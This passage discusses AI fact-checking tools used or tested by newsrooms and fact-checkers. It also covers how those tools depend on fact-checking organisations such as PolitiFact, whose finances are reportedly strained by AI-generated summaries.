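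Newsrooms and fact-checking organisations already use or test such tools. NewsBreak released a public demonstration of VeraCT Scan, and DeVerna and colleagues list Snopes among the organisations testing language models. These tools also rely on fact-checking organisations, and the GPT models with web search cited PolitiFact more than any other source. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, blamed AI-generated summaries for part of fact-checkers' financial trouble at the international conference in June 2026. If such organisations publish less, a program that searches the web will find fewer reliable verdicts.
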